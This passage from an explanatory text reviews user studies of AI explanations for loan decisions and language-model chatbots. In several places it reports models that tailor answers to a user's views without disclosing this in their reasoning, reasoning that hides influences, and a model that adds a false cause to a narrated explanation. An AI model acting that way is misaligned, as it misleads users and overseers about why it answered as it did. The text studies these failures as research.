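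The equivalent for a loan officer would be to see whether similar past borrowers repaid. The lender can show whether Cara repaid, because she got her loan. Ben was refused, so nobody knows whether he would have repaid, and the officer can't tell from his file whether the model was wrong about him.

### Examples that hid them

Casolin and colleagues ran a larger experiment and got nearly the opposite result for examples. Their 274 participants named the species of birds in 12 photographs, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12. One group saw only the suggestion, while the other groups also saw SHAP highlights, two similar photographs, or both.

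| Explanation | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Switched to a correct suggestion | Resisted a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 66.9 | 41 | 89 |
| Features | 61.4 | 65.5 | 33 | 84 |
| Examples | 58.1 | 65.4 | 49 | 79 |
| Both | 57.8 | 63.4 | 50 | 73 |

People who saw examples, with or without highlights, accepted more of the AI's correct suggestions than people who saw only highlights. They also rejected fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. Overall, final answers were no more accurate with any kind of explanation than with the suggestion alone, and combining examples with highlights brought no benefit.

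On average, all four groups did better than both the AI and their own first answers, but this apparent complementary performance combines people who started below the AI's level with people who started above it. Those who started below it improved but did not clearly overtake the AI. Those who started above it improved only in the group without explanations, and even there the evidence was weak.

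These examples had no labels, which is probably the main difference from Chen and colleagues' study. Casolin and colleagues left out the species names and the AI's past predictions so that the examples wouldn't contain more information than the highlights. Participants therefore couldn't see whether the AI had been wrong about similar birds. They saw two photographs that resembled the one in question, which can make a wrong answer look reasonable, as nearest neighbours did for misread digits.

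A second part of the experiment separates understanding from deciding. Participants had to work out the AI's suggestion for four new photographs from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it had suggested, people with examples beat people with highlights by about 34 percentage points. So examples made the AI's wrong answers easier to predict, yet people who saw them were more easily misled by such answers. (Casolin and colleagues point out that participants may have recognised what the AI was suggesting without knowing why.)

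### Two studies of loan decisions

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, asked 179 people to decide on four loan applications, before and after seeing an explanation of a model's prediction. The model was right about two of the four. Each person saw either feature scores from LIME, rules from Anchors, or counterfactuals.

People were most satisfied with rules and found them easiest to understand. They were least satisfied with counterfactuals, but only the people who saw counterfactuals made significantly more correct decisions than before, by an average of 0.31 out of four. Feature scores made people agree with the model less often than before, and that group ended up agreeing with it least. Agreeing less often isn't necessarily bad when half of the model's predictions are wrong.

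The researchers also told some participants that the model was 96 per cent accurate and others that the same model was 63 per cent accurate. Those who believed the higher figure made fewer correct decisions even before the explanations. About three-quarters of the improvement with counterfactuals came from people who believed the lower figure, whose average rose from 2.39 correct decisions to 2.84.

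That last figure conflicts with another result in the paper. The same group reportedly agreed with the model on an average of 3.48 of the four applications after the explanation. Only two of the model's four predictions were correct, so people who disagreed with it 0.52 times on average could have made at most 2.52 correct decisions. Either number could be wrong, and the main finding depends on this group. The study also had no group without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at each application twice.

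Another loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, did include such groups. Its 288 participants decided on eight applications with no AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with the prediction and one of four explanations: similar cases, SHAP scores, a rule or counterfactuals. According to the abstract, counterfactuals led to higher accuracy. In the main test, however, their effect (p = 0.0149) was not significant at the 0.01 threshold, which the researchers had set because they were testing several hypotheses. Direct comparisons between the groups found no significant differences either. The results of both loan studies lean towards counterfactuals, but together they are weak evidence that counterfactuals help people judge someone else's application.

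The similar cases in this study came with the AI's predictions but not the true outcomes, and they had no measurable effect. This fits the idea that Chen and colleagues' participants benefited from seeing the AI's past mistakes.

The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, a personality trait meaning how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They expected people who scored higher to benefit more from explanations, but accuracy was about the same in the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of the sample (p = 0.78). A lender would therefore have little reason to vary the explanations it gives officers based on this trait.

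The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. People's odds of following a prediction were about 3.4 times as high when the screen showed high confidence as when it showed low confidence. But in the study's eight applications, the AI was right about two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. A lender that shows officers a confidence figure should first check that the figure matches how often the model is right.

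### How closely people read explanations

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had assumed that participants would read the explanations. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while the rest saw the importance of each feature as coloured highlights, a bar chart or text.

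In 45 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this second step. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87 per cent of the people who received it missed it. The instruction came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone who saw it, so this result may not show how people read when they are in doubt. People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

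When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. They could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but their final accuracy (72 per cent) was no higher than the AI's own (73 per cent). Explanations given as text or bar charts made people much more likely to switch than no explanation did, although the size of the effect is very uncertain. Fluent text seems to have persuaded people with no experience of AI whether or not the AI was right, as those who saw it switched in 77 per cent of cases when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong.

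Ana's lender might want to rewrite its feature scores as sentences to make them easier to read, which may well help applicants. If the lender gives the same sentences to officers, it should check whether the wording also makes the model's mistakes more convincing.

### Can the user check the answer?

In 2024, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had worked on Bansal's study, proposed a general reason for such results. They argued that an explanation helps people decide only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can trace it to see whether it reaches the exit. Ana's feature scores don't, because the −2.0 for her debt share shows why the formula refused her but gives no way to check whether she would have repaid.

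Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. In their five studies, as described by Casolin and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when they were easier to understand, and people used them more when a correct answer earned a larger reward.

Much of the evidence fits Fok and Weld's argument. Feature scores, which can't be checked against the truth, led people to follow wrong advice in Chen and colleagues' study, and texts led some of Spillner and colleagues' participants to do the same. Examples with true outcomes did help. An applicant can learn from a counterfactual what to change, but it contains no evidence of whether the applicant will repay. A reliable benefit for loan officers would therefore count against the argument, but the two loan studies don't establish one.

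The bird photographs fit less well. Participants could have compared the examples with the bird in question and with reference pictures of every species, but the examples still made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Chen and colleagues' examples also didn't strictly verify anything, because an AI that was wrong about two similar people could still be right about the third.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject verifiability as a general requirement. They say it matters only to the extent that an explanation directly reveals the correct answer, and that explanations can also help indirectly. For instance, a note that the model is often wrong about people recovering from an illness wouldn't show whether Ana will repay, but it would give the officer a reason to rely more on what they know about her. It still seems good for designers to check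 first whether an explanation meets Fok and Weld's condition, but one that doesn't may be useful if it helps people recognise when to trust their own judgement.

### How much could an explanation help?

When an experiment finds no benefit, the explanation may be bad, or people may already have been doing about as well as anyone could. Guo and colleagues propose calculating the possible benefit first. Their method uses an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how the available information relates to the outcomes and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. The ideal decision-maker's average score is

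R = Σ p(v) × max [ Σ p(s | v) × u(a, s) ]

Here v is the information about a case, s is the true state (such as "will repay"), a is the action and u is the payoff. The inner sum is over the possible states, the maximum is over the possible actions, and the outer sum is over the possible values of v.

Take another 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay, and let each correct decision be worth one point. Someone who knows only that figure does best by approving everyone, which scores 60. Now suppose the files show that 50 applicants have light debts, of whom 45 would repay, and 50 have heavy debts, of whom 15 would. Approving the first group and refusing the second scores 45 + 35 = 80. The method then has three steps:

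1. **Find the most that better use of the files could add.** Here it is 80 − 60 = 20 points. If it were close to zero, no explanation could make much difference.
2. **Subtract what people already achieve.** If officers' decisions without explanations contain enough information to score 74, there are 6 points left to gain.
3. **Run the experiment.** If explanations raise officers' scores by 3 points, they deliver half of what was possible.

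The ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation, because software produces it from the file and prediction they already have. Anyone who expects explanations to help is therefore assuming that people overlook or misuse information they already have. If officers know things that aren't in the file, such as the reason for an applicant's debts, the ceiling is higher than 80. Guo and colleagues allow for this by also giving the ideal decision-maker the officers' own decisions.

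They applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Participants were bad at this without help, and their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with LIME heatmaps, 8 with similar reviews, and 7 with heatmaps that highlighted words at random. The margins of error overlap, so much of the improvement may not have come from the content of the explanations.

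In the other experiment, Bansal's, most of the explanations added almost no information beyond people's own judgements, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues conclude that the calculation would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the study. Bansal's result is therefore good evidence about explanations for tasks that people already do well, but weaker evidence about tasks where they need help.

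The method only works with past cases whose outcomes are known, and someone has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is. Approving a borrower who defaults, for example, may cost a lender far more than refusing one who would have repaid. With text or images, software must first group similar cases together, because otherwise the ideal decision-maker could memorise the answers. The calculated ceiling then depends partly on the grouping. The ceiling for a task is also the same for every explanation, so a high ceiling shows that help is possible but not which explanation would provide it.

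### Learning when to trust the model

Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues combined 370 results from 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and explanations made no clear difference. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in those studies had been able to learn. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which people found out the correct answer after each case.

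Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people and AI working together with that of whichever did better alone, and reported the difference in standard deviations. A positive difference means complementary performance, where people and AI together do better than either alone.

| Studies with explanations | Results | Average gap | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on correct answers | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
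| Feedback on correct answers | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the outcomes how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because an officer who sees which of the model's refusals were mistakes can start to notice what the explanations for those mistakes have in common.

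The evidence is still tentative. The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for the other study characteristics in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, but these checks can't replace an experiment.

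Feedback is also hard to provide in lending, because a loan can take years to go wrong. The lender could avoid this delay by training officers on old applications and revealing after each decision whether the borrower repaid. Repayment is known only for loans the lender approved, so officers would learn when the model is too generous but not when it is too strict. To find out whether explanations help more than feedback alone, the lender could give them to a randomly chosen half of the officers during training. It could then test all the officers on other old cases, counting separately how often they reject good advice from the model and how often they accept bad advice.

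## Explaining language models and chatbots to users

A lender can check its loan formula against old repayment records because each application gets one score and each loan has one outcome. Suppose the lender also has a chatbot on its website, and when Ana asks whether she should apply again this year, it replies with three paragraphs of advice. The reply comes from a language model, a neural network that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on everything before it. Researchers designed most feature, example and rule explanations for models that give a single answer, so the lender can't simply reuse them for the chatbot.

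### When the output is a text

If Ana asks "Why did you say that?", she could mean the advice to wait, a figure in the second paragraph or the whole reply. The formula gives her one number to ask about, but in a 150-word reply the model chooses 150 words, one after another. If the conversation so far has 200 words, a complete feature attribution would need 30,000 scores, one for each pair of input and output words. These scores would still omit the effect of earlier words in the reply on later ones.

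The input is also harder to define, because it includes Ana's earlier messages, the chatbot's earlier replies, instructions from the lender that she can't see, and any documents the software has looked up. Methods such as LIME remove parts of the input to see how the output changes, but a conversation with one message missing may no longer make sense.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so Ana could ask the same question twice and get different advice. An explanation may therefore have to account for how often the chatbot recommends waiting, not just why it did so once.

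### Highlighted words and passages

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compares several ways of highlighting the input. In a fact-checking example about the Rodney King riots, single-word highlights might include "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Another method links phrases in the claim to phrases in the evidence, such as "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County". The linked phrases are much closer to an argument that a reader could follow.

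Two common tests of whether highlighted words faithfully explain a model's prediction remove words and measure how its confidence changes. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident that a claim is true. If its confidence drops to 40 per cent without the highlighted words, those words mattered. If its confidence is still 85 per cent with only the highlighted words, they were nearly enough by themselves. However, a text with missing words is unlike what the model normally reads, so confidence may drop for that reason alone.

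In Sun's comparison, linked phrases did best on most measures, but passing the removal test traded off against matching the words people would have highlighted. Sun also found that single-word highlights could score well on faithfulness and still be a poor guide to whether a model had used the documents it was given.

If the chatbot highlights a passage in the lender's terms and conditions, Ana will probably assume both that the passage influenced the reply and that it supports the reply. Either can be true without the other, and reading the passage lets her check only whether it supports the reply.

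### Source documents in place of past cases

The closest equivalent to Ben's or Cara's file would be another customer's conversation. But conversations have no fixed set of figures to compare, and showing one to Ana could reveal far more than an income and a debt share. Source documents are more practical. They let the user check the model's answer, which seems to be how explanations help decisions most, although they don't illustrate how the model behaves, as a past case does.

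In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested source documents with 208 people who were not professional fact-checkers. Each person saw eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

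All three groups saw the verdict and the percentage. The first group also read an explanation of the verdict. For the windmill claim, the explanation was that the claim came from a misrepresented quotation, and that a well-placed windmill could within three years generate as much energy as was used to build it. The second group instead read an explanation of the AI's certainty, which listed where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted. The third group read no explanation.

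| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right (per cent) | 76 | 71 | 73 |
| Used it when it was wrong (per cent) | 39 | 32 | 36 |
| Opened every document (per cent of people) | 57 | 55 | 83 |
| Said they had used the documents (per cent of decisions) | 71 | 65 | 68 |
| Rated helpfulness of explanations (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |

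People used the AI's correct verdicts about twice as often as its wrong ones, and explanations made no significant difference to this. People given an explanation opened fewer documents than those without one, but reported using the documents about as often. Some said explanations had helped them spot errors in the AI's logic, while others found the explanations of certainty contradictory.

Warren and colleagues conclude that the documents enabled people to judge the AI's output successfully. That is plausible, but the study can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. The setup also encouraged reading, since the documents were one click away on the same screen. All but three of the 208 people opened at least one. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked. Ana's lender should therefore show the relevant paragraph inside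 the chat instead of linking to a long document.

It should also name the source. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names, and some participants trusted documents more because they contained statistics, even though they didn't know where the numbers came from.

### Policies and summaries of behaviour

The lender could publish the instructions it gives its chatbot, such as "never advise a customer to borrow more to repay a debt". Users may mistake an instruction for a description of what the chatbot always does, which the lender can find out only by testing it. Some of the Vancouver participants made the opposite mistake and took a learned rule for an instruction.

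Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such tests. Their software looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and collects 30 replies to each version. In one case, a language model had to explain a short piece of code that picks a random number between 2 and 11. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the software renamed two of the code's variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. Other names that suggested a range also triggered it. This supports a rule that a programmer could use: *if the variable names suggest a range, check the model's arithmetic.*

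The causes of a model's response can be hard to guess. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy. Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI agent tools for reading the model's internal activity, but the agent predicted the effects of edits no better with them than from the conversation alone.

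An investigation costs about one or two dollars, so the lender could afford to study common questions but not every reply. Some behaviour changes with trivial differences in wording for no apparent reason, and no short rule will describe it. The readers in these tests were AI agents, so we don't yet know whether such summaries would help Ana.

### Reasons in the model's own words

Unlike the loan formula, a chatbot can also write a reason for its own answer. Sun distinguishes systems that answer and then explain, systems that explain and then answer, and systems that learn to produce both together.

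After a model writes "refuse", a good case for refusing is a natural continuation, whatever led to that word. Asking for the reason first doesn't fully solve this, because the model may already favour one answer and write a reason that leads to it. An explanation can therefore be plausible, meaning that people find it clear and convincing, without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

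One test of faithfulness inserts a word into the input and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether its explanation mentions the word. Suppose a language model assesses written loan applications, and adding the word "divorced" to Ana's application changes its answer from approval to refusal. If its explanation mentions only her debts, it has left out the word that changed the answer. Passing the test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than failing it is of unfaithfulness. Sun notes the objection that such tests show only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent, not whether the same process produced both.

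In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how such reasons affect decisions. They asked a language model to predict whether people earned more than a certain amount or whether students would pass a course, and then to explain its prediction. Each of 320 participants judged 20 cases. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

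None of the explanations made people more accurate (p = 0.44). People followed the model more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.03), and much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The text appeared word by word to encourage reading, so skimming is less likely to explain the lack of benefit here than in Spillner and colleagues' study.

### Written step-by-step reasoning

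Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, which often improves their answers. These steps look like the record of reasoning that some professionals want. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, found that fact-checkers need explanations that trace a model's reasoning, refer to specific evidence and point out uncertainty. But the steps may improve an answer without reliably showing how the model reached it.

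It is hard to tell from the text which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small language models solve maths problems, then restarted them 50 times from each point in their reasoning. They measured a step's importance as

importance = P(same final answer after the step) − P(same final answer before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the set-up and should check again. This had no effect on the chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the position of point A, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent, which gives that step an importance of 0.42. Both steps look like ordinary self-checking. Other language models that read the reasoning could only partly identify the important steps, especially when the final answer was correct.

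A model's reasoning can also leave out an influence on its answer altogether. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The models also received signs of the user's views, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had fetched, such as emails or browsing history.

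Between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the user's preference, depending on how the model learned of it. The researchers also checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this decision for 30, the rate of unstated tailoring is 20 per cent. In all 15 models, this rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference was in fetched material than when it was in the user's message. Telling the models to state how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap in seven models but widened it in four. In four of the seven, the instruction increased unstated tailoring when the preference was in the user's message, so the narrower gap was not a real improvement.

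Another language model judged what the reasoning disclosed. A second judge found more disclosures but the same overall pattern. The risk for Ana is that the chatbot reads in her file that she is keen to borrow, encourages her to apply, and leaves her keenness out of the reasoning it shows her.

Users are unlikely to notice when a language model's explanation leaves out a step. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to read a model's reasoning about a moral question and say whether it contained an error. Participants spotted 69 per cent of contradictions and 66 per cent of invented details, but only 39 per cent of omissions. When the reasoning was sound, 16 per cent still reported an error. Confident wording made people less likely to spot errors, but didn't change how much they said they trusted the model. Trust was mostly associated with agreeing with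 the model's verdict. Each person judged only one example, so people might improve with practice, although a missing step leaves them little to notice.

### Putting Ana's scores into words

A language model can also explain another model. The lender could give it the three scores behind Ana's refusal and ask for a short paragraph. A faithful version would be:

*Compared with the average applicant, your debt share of 40 per cent took 2.0 points off your score. Your income of 46 thousand added 0.6 and your five years in the job added 0.5. You scored −0.9 and needed 0.*

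Here is another version:

*Your debt share of 40 per cent took 2.0 points off your score because you have been relying on credit for everyday spending. Your income of 46 thousand added 0.6 and your five years in the job added 0.5. You scored −0.9 and needed 0.*

The language model added a false cause to the second version, although that version reads more like a human explanation and all its numbers are right. The formula contains nothing about Ana's spending, and her debts come from an illness. She may conclude that the lender has searched her bank statements, and waste her complaint on a record that doesn't exist. Software that checks only the numbers would pass both versions. The lender has to trace every statement to an input, a score or the formula, and delete any it can't trace. Because there are only three scores, it could also avoid the problem with a fixed template.

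The best evidence for narration comes from a 2025 study by David Martens and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues summarize. Members of the public found narratives more convincing than SHAP scores alone in 93 per cent of cases, and tests showed that they tended to understand the model's reasoning much better. The narratives did not affect how often people agreed with the model.

Other studies relied on ratings. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay people rated SHAP charts as easier to understand with a general commentary, and easier still when the commentary fitted their situation. Experts saw little difference between the two commentaries. In *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026), non-experts rated stories as more accessible and coherent than SHAP plots. Truss and colleagues found that perceived understanding rose, and their analysis suggests this may also explain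 part of the rise in trust. If so, Ana might trust the lender more after reading the invented cause, because she would feel she understood the refusal.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models write narratives explaining the SHAP scores for predictions of a household's weekly electricity use. Other language models acted as the readers and did five tasks with and without the narratives. The narratives did not improve accuracy on any task. When judging how far off each prediction was, the readers were right 41.7 per cent of the time with the scores and performance figures, and 39.2 per cent when they also had a narrative.

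Narratives also made the readers more confident, and a control test showed that this was due to the presence of text rather than its content. When the input was unlike anything in the training data, narratives made the readers worse at recognising that the prediction was unreliable, because the text made the strange input seem reasonable. People may react differently from language models, so these results are a reason to test narratives on people, but they don't measure how much harm narratives do.

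### Answering follow-up questions

Unlike a written explanation, a chatbot can try to answer questions that the lender didn't expect. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, Gaole He and Nilay Aishwarya (2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations. People who used the conversational interface understood the AI system better and trusted it more. Both groups relied on the system too much, and conversations powered by language models made this worse. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something after receiving an explanation.

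Users may also gain from a conversation simply because it gives them more information. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of interaction while keeping the information equal. In their laboratory study, 64 people explored counterfactuals with fixed settings, settings that the system varied at random, or settings they controlled themselves. Those who controlled the settings did no better on tests of understanding and reported the most mental demand and frustration. A lender that compares a chatbot with a letter should therefore make sure the letter contains the same facts.

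A conversation could also adapt to how much the user trusts the system. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, both with AI advice. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. Showing people reasons for the advice when their trust was low, and reasons against it when their trust was high, reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent. But participants had to rate their trust after every case, which a loan officer with forty cases a day would probably not tolerate. Attempts to infer trust from behaviour were not accurate enough to replace the ratings.

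Suppose Ana asks the lender's chatbot, "What if I earned 50 thousand?" The language model should pass the new figure to the formula and report the result, because she couldn't tell a fluent guess from a calculation. If her debt share stayed at 40 per cent, the lender would still refuse her, but if her debt payments stayed the same, she would score 0.14 and get the loan. A good chatbot would ask her which she meant before answering.
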